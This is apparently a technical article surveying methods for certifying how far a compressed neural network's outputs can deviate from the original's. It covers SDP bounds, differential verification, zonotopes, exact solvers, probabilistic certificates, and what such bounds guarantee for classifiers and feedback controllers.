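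In the first example, the reference network had one input, one output and one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, with weights and biases drawn from a standard normal distribution and inputs from −10 to 10. Drummond and colleagues synthesised small networks with one hidden layer of one to nine neurons. The bound held in every case but was conservative, and it decreased with each additional neuron. The largest observed error did not always decrease; for example, it did not at two neurons. The results appear only in a plot with a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000, for a network whose outputs lie between roughly 0 and 35. Even if the plot shows squared errors, the bottom of the scale would correspond to an error of √10, or about 3, which is nearly a tenth of the output range.

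The second example compares synthesis with pruning. The reference network had four hidden layers of four neurons and 56 weights made from sines and cosines. Synthesis produced a network with three layers of three neurons and 24 weights. Removing the 32 smallest weights from the original also left 24, but the pruned network's output was a constant 0.5. The synthesised network reproduced some of the variation in the reference network's output.

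This comparison favours synthesis because the pruned network was not retrained, as it normally would be. Drummond and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might have recovered its performance. They also tried diagonal multiplier matrices, which couple far fewer neurons. This made the computation faster but produced a different network.

The proposed loop for choosing the network's size starts with a very small network, solves the SDP, and compares both the certified bound and the largest error on sampled inputs with their tolerances. If neither is small enough, it adds neurons or layers and repeats. The loop can stop when either is small enough, but only the certified bound gives a guarantee.

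Once the weights are known, the multipliers no longer need to be tied together. Solving the ordinary SDP for the finished network with every multiplier free can only tighten the bound. One could then fix the multipliers, solve for better weights, which is also a convex problem, and alternate between the two steps. In exact arithmetic, no step makes the bound worse. The paper doesn't test this. If the small network will run on integer hardware, its weights also need rounding, and the final bound must include the rounding error.

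Drummond and colleagues call their results preliminary and list looseness, scaling and the treatment of the bilinear problem as open questions. Their examples are tiny, partly because SDPs scale poorly. For now, synthesis is a plausible way to design a network with a few dozen neurons, but there is no evidence that it works for larger ones.

### Training networks that tolerate compression

Training can prepare a reference network for compression, and Dang and colleagues do this for quantisation. Solving their bilinear problem bounds the error of every quantised version within a given distance, called the quantisation diameter. This is too slow to repeat at every training step, so they use interval bound propagation during training.

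Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range. Suppose the input is 0.6, the weights in two successive layers are 0.8 and 0.6, and quantisation may move each weight by up to 0.05. The first neuron's output lies between 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. The second neuron's output lies between 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 and 0.65 × 0.51 = 0.3315. The reference network outputs 0.288, so no quantised version is off by more than 0.0435. The method takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, and training can lower the bound by gradient descent like any other loss.

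Dang and colleagues tested their method on MNIST digits, a similar set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10 photographs. They report non-trivial accuracy guarantees for several architectures and a significant improvement from robust training.

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) has a different goal, which is to train a network whose compressed versions keep classifying images correctly even when an adversary changes every pixel by up to ε. For each batch of images, its method, CACTUS, computes the loss of the full network and of a compressed version, and adjusts the weights to lower both. Each loss combines ordinary accuracy with an interval bound on a small box around an adversarial example.

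For pruning, CACTUS removes a random share of the smallest weights, between 25% and 75%, and picks a new share for every batch. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS searches for the most harmful shift of up to η in every weight and trains against it. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step, so if the search finds the worst shift exactly, that shift is at least as harmful as quantisation with any step size up to 2η. In practice the search uses gradient steps, which may miss the worst shift, so training alone gives no guarantee. The certified figures come from a separate verification program that checks the finished network.

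The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. SABR is a certified training method that does not account for compression. QA-IBP trains on interval bounds of the quantised network itself. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*.

| Training method | Accuracy, uncompressed | Certified, uncompressed | Accuracy, 8-bit | Certified, 8-bit |
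|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.4% | 35.1% | 42.2% | 1.1% |
| QA-IBP | 36.8% | 22.5% | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| CACTUS | 51.3% | 32.7% | 49.4% | 28.8% |

CACTUS loses a little on the uncompressed network and gains a great deal on the 8-bit one. The size of that gain needs confirmation, because Xu and Singh also report that SABR's certified accuracy fell from 35.1% to 12.1% with 16-bit floating-point weights. That format normally changes a weight by less than 0.05%, which should have little effect, so something else in the conversion or the checking may have contributed.

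CACTUS's advantage over SABR depends on the type of pruning. When 70% of the network was pruned by removing whole structures such as filters, CACTUS certified 30.4% of images and SABR 22.4%. When the pruning removed individual weights within each layer, the figures were 32.5% and 31.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A network trained for pruning also did worse when quantised to 8 bits, with 21.6% certified. Training with CACTUS took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantisation, compared with 296 for SABR.

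These methods certify different things:

| Method | What the certificate limits | Inputs covered | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP error bound, including synthesis | difference from the reference output | every input in the input set | one compressed network |
| Dang and colleagues | difference from the reference output | a finite dataset | all quantised versions within the diameter |
| CACTUS with a verifier | whether the label is correct | a small box around each certified test image | one compressed network |

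A compressed network can pass the CACTUS test even if its scores are far from those of the reference, because the test compares only labels. A small error bound shows that the compressed network behaves like the reference, even where the reference is wrong. If a verifier proves that both networks give the correct label throughout the same box, their labels also agree there.

After either kind of training, an engineer still has to run the SDP to bound the output difference. Training against shifts in the weights should reduce the true error, but neither paper measures its effect on an SDP bound.

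## Choosing between semi-definite programming and other methods

An SDP is a slow way to bound the difference between the outputs of a network and its compressed version. The alternatives range from a formula based only on the sizes of the weights to exact searches through the neurons' on-off patterns. All of them have handled larger networks than the 40 neurons that Li, Drummond and Duncan reached, and some also cover the integer arithmetic that their SDP leaves out.

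### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The cheapest bound multiplies norms. Let the norm of a list of numbers be its largest absolute entry, and the norm of a matrix the largest sum of absolute values in any row. A matrix of norm 3 then makes a list at most three times as large. For a network with m layers whose biases stay the same, Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin (2025), in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks*, prove that

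error ≤ Σₖ ‖Wₘ‖ ⋯ ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ · ‖Wₖ − W′ₖ‖ · ‖y′ₖ₋₁‖

Here W and W′ are the weights of the reference and compressed networks, y′ₖ₋₁ is the input to layer k of the compressed network, and the sum runs over all layers. Each term is the error that one layer introduces, multiplied by the norms of the layers after it.

The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. If a layer has weights W and input y in one network, and weights W′ and input y′ in the other, the values before its activation function differ by W(y − y′) + (W − W′)y′. The layer multiplies the existing error by at most ‖W‖, and the change in the weights adds at most ‖W − W′‖ · ‖y′‖. An activation function whose slope lies between −1 and 1 doesn't increase this difference.

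For the earlier chain of two neurons, in which compression changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.5, the formula gives a bound of 0.105, which is exactly the worst-case error. For two neurons side by side whose errors cannot add up, the formula gives a bound of 0.1, while the SDP proves a bound of 0.05.

This bound can grow quickly with depth. In a network without biases, the norm of y′ₖ₋₁ is at most the largest input norm times the norms of the earlier compressed layers, so every term in the bound contains the product of the norms of all layers but one. Suppose every layer has norm 2, every weight change has norm 0.01 and the inputs have norm at most 1. The bound is then 4 × 0.01 × 2³ = 0.32 for four layers and about 105,000 for twenty.

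Real errors seldom grow like this. The norm of a row describes the case where every incoming value is as large as possible and has the same sign as its weight. A row with ten weights of 0.3 and ten of −0.3 has norm 6, but its output is zero if all the incoming values are equal. The product of the norms describes the case where the worst happens in every layer at once.

Houache and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, two image classifiers with 18 and 53 layers. The best previous formula used the largest layer norm for every layer and gave bounds of about 10⁴⁰ and 10¹⁰⁹. Using each layer's own norm reduced them to 10³² and 10⁵³. The largest observed errors were around 10³. Most of the gap comes from multiplying the layer norms together. The typical layer norm in ResNet18 is about 44, and 44¹⁷ is about 10²⁸.

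The formula predicts how the error shrinks with finer steps, up to a constant factor, but it ignores the signs of the weight errors. Rounding to the nearest step instead of rounding down halves the largest weight error, as one extra bit would. But Houache and colleagues found that rounding to nearest needed about four fewer bits on average to reach the original accuracy, probably because the errors from rounding down all have the same sign and accumulate.

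Norm products are still useful for networks with two or three layers, or as a quick check on other bounds. They work for pruned weights, since W′ may contain zeros. An engineer can account for the rounding of hidden values by adding half a step times the norms of the later layers. Clamping needs a separate check that no hidden value leaves the format's range.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

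Computing a range for the difference between the two networks at every neuron is tighter than subtracting their output ranges. In the chain of two neurons with x between −1 and 1, the reference output lies between 0 and 0.48 and the compressed output between 0 and 0.375, so subtracting the ranges shows only that the error lies between −0.375 and 0.48.

Differential analysis subtracts one network from the other before estimating the worst case, so the large part they have in common cancels. It carries the first neuron's error forward and adds the effect of the change in the second weight, which puts the output error between −0.03 and 0.105.

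Paulsen and co-workers built ReluDiff on this idea in 2020. It passes difference intervals through the layers of two ReLU networks with the same shape. If the result is too wide, it splits the input box and repeats the calculation until it proves that the tolerance holds or finds an input that violates it. NeuroDiff, its successor from the same year, replaces the fixed intervals after each ReLU with sloping lines. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes NeuroDiff as more precise.

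Plain difference intervals don't record how the errors of two neurons are related. For the two-neuron example, ReLU(0.8x) + ReLU(−0.8x), they allow both errors to reach 0.05 at once and give a bound of 0.1, as the norm product does. Splitting the input box at x = 0 lowers the bound to 0.05, the same as the SDP's, because one neuron is off in each half. The SDP gives this bound without splitting, which matters when a network has too many inputs to split.

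### Adding rounding and clamping

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle rounded weights but not rounded hidden values. Zhang and colleagues added support for these in *QEBVerif*, which widens the difference interval at each hidden neuron by half a rounding step in both directions. It also has to distinguish 18 combinations of neuron states instead of nine, because a reference ReLU can be always on, always off or undecided, while a clamped neuron's interval can lie below, inside or above the clamping range, or cross the lower limit, the upper limit or both.

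The added half-steps can dominate the result. In the paper's worked example, the hidden step size is 0.25, so rounding widens the interval of each hidden neuron by 0.25. The interval entering each of the two hidden neurons has a total width of 0.3275, so about three quarters of that width comes from rounding.

To limit this build-up, *QEBVerif* has a symbolic mode that expresses lower and upper bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs. Two contributions of 0.3x and −0.3x then cancel, whereas the widths of their intervals would add. The table compares this mode with plain difference intervals and with separate analysis of the two networks. The results are for one ACAS Xu network, the smallest of the five input boxes and 25 tasks, each requiring a proof that the error stays below a given tolerance.

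| Bits | Separate analysis: width, proofs | Difference intervals: width, proofs | Symbolic mode: width, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70, 15 | 0.70, 15 | 145.7, 0 |
| 6 | 1.43, 5 | 1.41, 5 | 2.58, 10 |
| 10 | 3.67, 0 | 3.67, 0 | 0.01, 25 |

Tracking the difference with plain intervals barely helped here. The symbolic mode worked very well at 10 bits but didn't help at 4, probably because its linear bounds have to cover large rounding errors in six successive layers. Difference intervals did help on the MNIST digit classifiers. For a network with two layers of 100 neurons at 8 bits, separate analysis gave an average width of 24.6 and proved none of 150 tasks. Difference intervals reduced the average width to 6.0 and proved 66 tasks, while the symbolic mode reduced it to 2.1 and proved 108.

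On the largest classifier, which had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the symbolic mode at 8 bits reduced the average width of the bounds from 226 to 6.2. It took about four and a half minutes per task but proved only 27 of the 150. All three methods give valid bounds, so an engineer can run them all and keep the narrowest.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If x = ε₁, the values entering the neurons ReLU(0.8x) and ReLU(0.75x) are 0.8ε₁ and 0.75ε₁, so their difference is exactly 0.05ε₁. Multiplying by a weight matrix never loses precision, because it only changes the coefficients.

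Precision is lost at the activation functions. If the value s entering a ReLU ranges from l below zero to u above zero, the usual zonotope encloses the output as

λs + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where ε is a new unknown. The reference neuron becomes 0.4ε₁ + 0.2 + 0.2ε₂ and the compressed one 0.375ε₁ + 0.1875 + 0.1875ε₃. Their difference ranges from −0.4 to 0.425, although the true error lies between 0 and 0.05. Nearly all the excess comes from ε₂ and ε₃, which the method treats as independent even though the two neurons switch on at the same input. Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks in this separate way .

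A differential zonotope describes the difference directly. The two neurons' inputs differ by 0.05ε₁, and the difference in their outputs lies between zero and that value. The zonotope 0.025ε₁ + 0.025ε₄ therefore contains the output difference and ranges only from −0.05 to 0.05.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) introduced VeryDiff, a tool that uses differential zonotopes. On MNIST networks, these zonotopes let VeryDiff prove that two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance ε over larger input regions than it could without them. But they slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same label, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* gives a theoretical argument that this is a limit of differential analysis in general. Differential zonotopes could help again if the label property takes the network's confidence into account. A method designed to prove that output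 differences are small may therefore not be the best choice for an engineer who needs only matching labels.

### Rounding and clamping in one step

On integer hardware, a neuron computes clamp(round(s), 0, C). Passing a zonotope through the rounding and then the clamping adds two unknowns per neuron. Debbas and colleagues improve on this by handling both operations together. They enclose the function's staircase-shaped graph in one strip, λ̂s + μ̂ ± ê, which adds only one unknown.

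The best strip depends on where the range of s lies. If s stays within the representable range, the strip is s ± 0.5, and if every value in the range rounds to the same integer, the output is a constant with no error at all. When the range crosses a limit, the strip tilts. For s between −4 and 6 and an upper limit C of 15, it is

0.63s + 1.11 ± 1.42

Rounding first and clamping afterwards would give ± 1.5 and add an unknown. Avoiding this is a modest gain for one neuron, but the looseness multiplies through later layers. Debbas and colleagues prove that no narrower strip of this kind exists.

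Their constrained version also adds linear inequalities, such as requiring a ReLU output to be at least zero and at least its input. It then uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest error of each output. If a linear program takes more than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound instead, which is looser but still valid. Allowing up to four inequalities per undecided quantised neuron instead of two narrowed the result by less than 0.6% and took much longer.

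In 150 runs on the ACAS Xu networks, Debbas and colleagues compared both of their methods with the symbolic mode of *QEBVerif*:

| | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average width, all runs | 361.1 | 230.0 | 145.3 |
| Average time, all runs | 0.002 s | 0.382 s | 0.564 s |
| Width at ±3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Width at ±6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Width at ±13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
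| Width at ±26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The overall averages favour the symbolic mode because the largest boxes dominate them. On the two smallest boxes, constrained zonotopes were three to six times tighter and faster to compute. Which method is tighter also depends on the number of bits. At ±6/256, the widths were 5.1 against 34.3 for 6 bits, but 3.7 against 2.8 for 10 bits. All 150 runs used boxes around a single input point, so the box size at which the symbolic mode starts to outperform constrained zonotopes could differ for other inputs.

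For networks with few inputs, the plain zonotope's speed may matter more than its precision. Dividing each of the five inputs' ranges into eight parts turns a box of ±26/256 into 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes of ±3.25/256. At 0.002 seconds each, these would take about 66 seconds, less than the SDP needed for two networks of 40 neurons. If the other boxes gave similar results to the one at the centre, the average width would fall from about 1,100 to between 2 and 3. Some boxes may be harder, but the engineer can split those again.

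### Exact methods

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU network exactly. Suppose a neuron's input s lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. A variable z that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on, and four linear inequalities determine its output a:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ s,  a ≤ uz,  a ≤ s − l(1 − z)

Mixed-integer programming encodes each ReLU, a = max(0, s), exactly, using linear constraints and a binary variable z. The constraints force a = s when z = 1 and a = 0 when z = 0. To encode rounding, an integer variable k represents the rounded value of s, with s − 0.5 ≤ k ≤ s + 0.5. The solver looks for an input at which the error reaches the tolerance. If it finds one, the tolerance does not hold, and if it proves that none exists, the tolerance holds. Unlike an SDP, this method never fails because of a loose relaxation, but it may run out of time, since each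 undecided neuron can double the number of cases.

*QEBVerif* uses such a program as its second stage, when difference intervals fail to prove the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues add the hidden neurons' difference intervals as extra constraints, which make the program larger but help the solver rule out many combinations early. They allowed an hour per task on up to 24 processor threads, and report that the second stage settled many tasks the first could not. *QEBVerif* computes in 32-bit floating point, and integer-programming solvers accept small violations of their constraints, so calling the method "exact" assumes that rounding errors do not change the result.

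Another exact tool is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) uses one to check a compressed network after the original has passed the same check. The solver assigns "on" or "off" to one neuron after another until the conditions contradict each other. Often only a few of the assignments cause the contradiction. For example, if neuron 1 can't be off for any input in the set, assuming that it is off causes a contradiction whatever the states of neurons 2 and 3. *MUC-G4* saves the smallest set of assignments that still causes each contradiction, called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

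Before reusing a core saved from the original network, the method tests whether it still leads to a contradiction in the compressed network. If it does, the solver can skip every combination that contains the core. Otherwise, the solver searches those combinations again.

Li and Li tested quantised versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and found that at least 90% of the cores stayed valid in every case. Their method was 14.1 times faster on average than the same solver without saved cores, and it solved 34% of the problems on which the solver had previously timed out. They also trained eight MNIST networks, ranging from two layers of 10 neurons to twelve layers of 15 or two layers of 100, and removed 20% of the connections. The method was 9.2 times faster on average for these networks, but at most a fifth of the cores stayed valid in about one problem in six, and in three cases the method was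 much slower than starting afresh. Pruning apparently changes the pattern of active neurons more than quantisation does.

*MUC-G4* proves properties of the compressed network alone, such as a limit on one of its scores, but doesn't bound its distance from the original network. For many safety requirements this is more direct, because the engineer cares whether the compressed network meets the requirement, not whether it resembles the original. Li and Li measured the speed-ups against a plain solver they wrote themselves, and a modern verifier might be faster than both.

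### Certificates for most inputs

A worst-case bound can be large because of a tiny part of the input set. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li) therefore certifies that the error stays within a tolerance for at least a stated share of inputs, such as 99.99%. It first computes linear functions of the input that lie below and above the error, much as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the input as random and bounds the probability that these functions exceed the tolerance.

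The last step uses Bernstein's inequality. For a random quantity Z with variance σ² that never differs from its mean by more than M,

P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Earlier probabilistic methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of Z. Bernstein's inequality is tighter when the variance is small, and compression errors usually vary little over the input set.

Both inequalities can still certify far fewer input values than the error bounds allow. In the paper's example, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies 13.9% of input values and Bernstein's certifies 23.6%, but a direct calculation certifies 78% (7/9). The upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound is below −0.5 only when x is below −5/9. The inequalities are more useful for networks with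 many inputs, where the exact distribution is harder to calculate.

For pruned networks, *SimCert* puts each removed neuron back as a dummy that always outputs zero. The two networks then have the same shape, and the error at a removed neuron is the reference neuron's output. The same method would let other differential tools handle pruning.

The largest test involved pruning a CIFAR-10 photo classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. Only thirty randomly chosen pixels in the image could vary. The table shows how much they could change before the certificate failed. The worst-case figures come from NeuroDiff.

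| Share pruned | Tolerance | Radius for all inputs | Radius for 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19% |

Allowing the guarantee to fail on one input in 10,000 therefore increased the radius by 9% to 20%. That gain seems too small to justify the exceptions in a safety argument. The exceptional inputs may lie close together, and a fault may produce exactly those inputs. Removing the ten-input neuron from the first section would easily satisfy a 99.99% certificate, because the neuron fires on only one input in 3.7 billion. *SimCert* also assumes that the inputs vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels and readings from related sensors usually change together.

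The worst-case column may be the more valuable result, because it shows that differential analysis can give a guarantee for every input in the box on a network with 10,240 hidden neurons, as long as few input dimensions vary.

### How the methods compare

No published study seems to compare an SDP error bound with these methods on the same pair of networks. Li, Drummond and Duncan compared their bounds only with sampled errors. Zhang and colleagues compared difference intervals with separate analysis, and Debbas and colleagues compared zonotopes with the symbolic mode of *QEBVerif*. The table therefore lists what each method covers and the largest networks in the tests described here, but doesn't rank the methods by tightness.

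| Method | What the result covers | Largest test | Activations | Pruning | Rounded hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm products | every input, but very loose in deep networks | 53 layers | slope at most 1 | yes | with an extra term |
| Differential intervals or linear bounds | every input, tightest on small boxes | 10,240 hidden neurons | ReLU | with dummy neurons | yes, in *QEBVerif* |
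| Zonotopes, networks analysed separately | every input, tightest on small boxes | 300 hidden neurons | ReLU | not tested | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | every input, exact if it finishes | ACAS Xu and MNIST networks | ReLU | possible | yes, in *QEBVerif* |
| *MUC-G4* | every input, for a property of the compressed network | 300 hidden neurons | ReLU | yes | no |
| *SimCert* | a stated share of inputs | 10,240 hidden neurons | ReLU | yes | no |
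| SDP | every input, looser with each layer | 40 hidden neurons per network | ReLU tested, many others possible | one small test | possible, not tested |

The entries under "every input" assume exact arithmetic. A strict proof needs outward rounding if it uses intervals or zonotopes, and a verified eigenvalue if it uses an SDP. A solved SDP has the advantage that its proof is a short list of multipliers, which another program can check without repeating the search, while a mixed-integer solver's proof may be a tree with millions of branches.

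### When to use an SDP

For a ReLU network with up to about ten inputs, differential analysis with splitting is the better starting point. It takes much less computation than the SDP, works with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and gives tighter bounds as the boxes shrink. The published SDP tests used networks with one input, where splitting works best. If the device rounds hidden values, *QEBVerif* and the joint round-and-clamp step already handle this, whereas the SDP would need the additional unknowns and constraints described earlier. If splitting leaves some boxes undecided for a particular tolerance, an engineer can pass them to a mixed-integer solver.

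An SDP is more attractive for a small network with dozens of inputs. That is too many inputs to split every one, and interval methods discard the relations between the errors of different neurons, which the SDP can keep in its pairwise constraints. With the full set of constraints, the SDP is practical for perhaps 50 neurons per network. A reduced set should allow a few hundred, although nobody has published a test of this on a pair of networks.

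The SDP also has an advantage for networks with smooth activation functions. A mixed-integer program has to approximate tanh with many straight pieces and account for the approximation error, while the SDP covers tanh with a few slope and sector constraints. Part of this advantage comes from the available software, though, because a differential interval tool could equally well use the fact that the output difference of two tanh neurons lies between zero and their input difference.

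The SDP bounds the 2-norm of all the output errors. An interval method bounds each output separately, and combining those bounds assumes that all the outputs reach their largest errors at the same input. The SDP may therefore give a much smaller bound when a requirement limits the total error, such as the length of the error in a force vector. It loses this advantage when each output has its own tolerance.

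An SDP is probably most useful for a small controller that needs a stability proof. Suppose the reference controller halves the state x of a machine at every time step, and compression adds an error e, so the next state is 0.5x + e. A constant bound of 0.05 on the error guarantees only that the state eventually gets within about 0.1 of zero. An SDP can also provide a bound that shrinks with the state, such as |e| ≤ 0.05|x|. Each state is then at most 0.55 times as large as the previous one, so the state converges to zero. Because this bound is a quadratic inequality, it fits directly into the LMIs that control engineers already use to prove stability.

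A full SDP covering both the original and compressed networks is not currently practical for networks with thousands of neurons. Differential linear bounds are the first thing to try, preferably on small boxes around the inputs that matter. If these bounds are too loose, checking the safety requirement directly on the compressed network may be more productive than continuing to try to bound how far its outputs are from the original's.

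## What a certificate can and cannot guarantee in safety-critical use

Suppose an engineer has an error bound that is small enough to use, from an SDP or from one of the faster methods. It guarantees that for every input x in the input set,

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ e

where f is the reference network, g is the compressed network and e is the bound. Both f and g are mathematical functions with known weights and a stated kind of rounding. The inequality contains nothing about the machine that the network controls or the chip that it runs on, so getting from it to a safe system takes several more steps.

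### When a classifier's decision stays the same

As noted earlier, compression can't change a classifier's label wherever the reference network's top score leads by more than √2·e. To see why, let r = g(x) − f(x) be the error in the scores. The gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by rᵢ − rⱼ, and

(rᵢ − rⱼ)² = 2(rᵢ² + rⱼ²) − (rᵢ + rⱼ)² ≤ 2e²

because rᵢ² + rⱼ² is at most the squared 2-norm of the whole error. No gap can change by more than √2·e, so a larger lead can't be lost.

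With e = 0.2, the required lead is 0.283. If the reference network gives 2.9 to "stop sign" and 2.5 to the runner-up, the lead is 0.4, so the compressed network still scores "stop sign" highest by at least 0.117. If the lead is only 0.25, the error could lower the top score by 0.141 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which would change the label.

The device usually holds only the compressed network, so it can't compute the reference's lead. But the rule also applies to the compressed network's lead, so if its top score leads by more than 0.283, the reference would give the same class. The device can check this at every step and pass inputs that fail the check to a slower program or a person.

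If the reference network assigns more than one label within an input box, its top two scores must tie somewhere in that box. At that point, no error bound above zero can guarantee that the compressed network assigns the same label.

A safety requirement may also demand that the label survive small disturbances of the input. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a quick check for a single network. Let L be a number that limits how much the gap between two scores changes per unit of change in the input. The label can't change within a distance ρ of x if the top score leads by more than L·ρ. For a compressed network the two allowances add up, so the reference's lead at x has to exceed

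L·ρ + √2·e

With L = 2, ρ = 0.05 and e = 0.2, that is 0.383, so the stop sign's lead of 0.4 is just large enough. All the disturbed inputs must also lie in the input set.

The rule helps more often when the bound is tighter. In the earlier case, the certified bound was 0.28 and the true worst-case error was 0.04, so the rule requires a lead of 0.396 when 0.057 would be enough. Every input with a lead between these two numbers keeps its label, but the engineer can't prove it. Likewise, a worst-case bound rules out a harmful deviation on a rare input only if the bound is smaller than the deviation that would cause harm.

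A worst-case bound also doesn't show how often large errors occur. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li point out that a pass-or-fail test on the worst case treats a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs the same as one that deviates on 10%. This criticism is fair when an engineer has to choose between two compressed networks that both fail the test.

### Requirements that carry over from the reference network

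Many safety requirements say that the output must stay out of some unsafe region. If someone has proved that the reference's output keeps a distance of at least d from that region, the compressed network's output keeps a distance of at least d − e. For any unsafe output y, the triangle inequality gives

‖g(x) − y‖ ≥ ‖f(x) − y‖ − ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≥ d − e

For example, suppose the reference network's steering command stays within 25 degrees of straight ahead, and anything beyond 28 degrees is unsafe. With an error bound of 2 degrees, the compressed network stays within 27 degrees, so it is safe. A bound of 4 degrees only guarantees that it stays within 29 degrees, which doesn't prove it safe, although it might still be.

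Some requirements limit a weighted sum of outputs. For example, two thrusters might be limited to 10 units of force in total. The error in their sum is at most √2·e, so if the reference network's total never exceeds 9 and e is 0.5, the compressed network's total never exceeds 9.71, which is below the 10 allowed.

A verifier that returns only "safe" or "not proved" gives no distance d from which to subtract the error bound e. The engineer can instead shrink the safe set by e before verifying the reference network. The same error bound then extends every safety result proved this way to the compressed network, which is its main advantage over verifying the compressed network directly. When there is only one requirement to check, direct verification is usually simpler, and it isn't affected by the looseness of e.

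Limits on how fast the output may change carry over less well from the reference network to the compressed one. With an error bound of e, the compressed network's output can change by up to 2e more than the reference's between two inputs, because the errors at those inputs can have opposite signs. Suppose an actuator tolerates steps of up to 0.3 and the reference never changes by more than 0.25 from one reading to the next. An error bound of 0.05 then allows steps of up to 0.35. The extra 2e doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer, so the compressed network can jump even where the reference is smooth, as networks with rounded inputs do.

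### A controller in a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the network's output changes the state of a machine, which becomes the network's next input. Small errors at each step can add up.

For example, a machine's state x might become 1.2x + u at the next step, where u is the controller's action. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. With the reference controller u = −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x, so the state halves at each step and approaches zero. The compressed controller applies the same rule but first rounds x toward zero to a multiple of 0.25. Rounding changes x by less than 0.25, so the controller's output error stays below 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175.

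When the state starts at 0.2, the compressed controller reads it as zero and does nothing. The state grows to 0.24 and then to 0.288, which the controller reads as 0.25, and the controller pushes the state back to 0.171. The state then grows again and keeps moving between 0.125 and 0.3 without settling, although the error bound is correct at every step.

Control engineers handle this by treating the error as a bounded disturbance. The loop with the compressed controller follows

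next x = 0.5x + error

where the error compares both controllers at the state the machine is actually in. After many steps the state can be no larger than 0.175/(1 − 0.5) = 0.35, and the real loop stays below 0.3. In general, if the reference loop multiplies the state by a factor a below 1, a constant error bound e keeps the state within e/(1 − a) in the long run. The table shows how strongly this depends on the reference loop.

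| Factor per step with the reference controller | Long-run limit on the state for e = 0.05 | Largest e that keeps the state between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | none (up to 5 more after 100 steps) | 0 |

The last column matters because the error bound holds only on the input set. Suppose that set runs from −1 to 1, the factor is 0.98 and e is 0.05. From x = 1 the state can move to 1.03, where the certificate no longer covers the next action. The long-run limit of 2.5 holds only if the error bound covers at least the inputs from −2.5 to 2.5. An engineer has to prove both the error bound and that the state never leaves the input set.

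An error that shrinks with the state doesn't always solve the problem either. In the previous section, a bound of 0.05|x| was enough for a loop that halves the state at each step. If the loop instead multiplies the state by 0.98, the same bound allows the state to grow by up to 3% per step.

Loops with several state variables can amplify an error far more than their rate of decay suggests. Suppose that at each step

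next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂ and next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + error

Without the error, both variables eventually fall by about half per step. A constant error of 0.05 pushes x₂ to 0.1 and x₁ to 2, which is 40 times the error. A stability proof therefore needs a model of the machine and usually a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest that shrinks at every step.

Drummond and colleagues cite work by Hertneck and co-workers (2018) in which meeting a bound on the difference between two controllers implies stability. The reference loop has to tolerate errors of that size, as the table illustrates, and the bound alone can't establish that it does.

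### Faults that the bound does not cover

The bound limits only the error that compression adds to the reference network's output. If the reference network mistakes a lorry for the sky, a bound of zero guarantees that the compressed network does too. Separate evidence is therefore needed that the reference network itself performs well.

Inputs outside the input set are easy to detect when the set is a box. The device compares each input with its lower and upper limits and switches to a fallback if any is out of range. This check takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

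A faulty sensor may cause errors that the bound doesn't cover, even if its reading stays inside the box. Suppose a distance sensor freezes at 40 metres while the real distance falls to 5. Both networks receive 40, so their outputs agree to within e, and both are wrong. The bound limits the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same reading, but not the difference between the compressed network's output at 40 metres and the reference network's output at 5.

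Any later retraining requires a new certificate. Storing a cryptographic hash of the weight file with the old certificate makes it easy to notice if that certificate is accidentally paired with the wrong weights. If the reference network is retrained too, the old bound still applies to the two old networks, but they may no longer be relevant.

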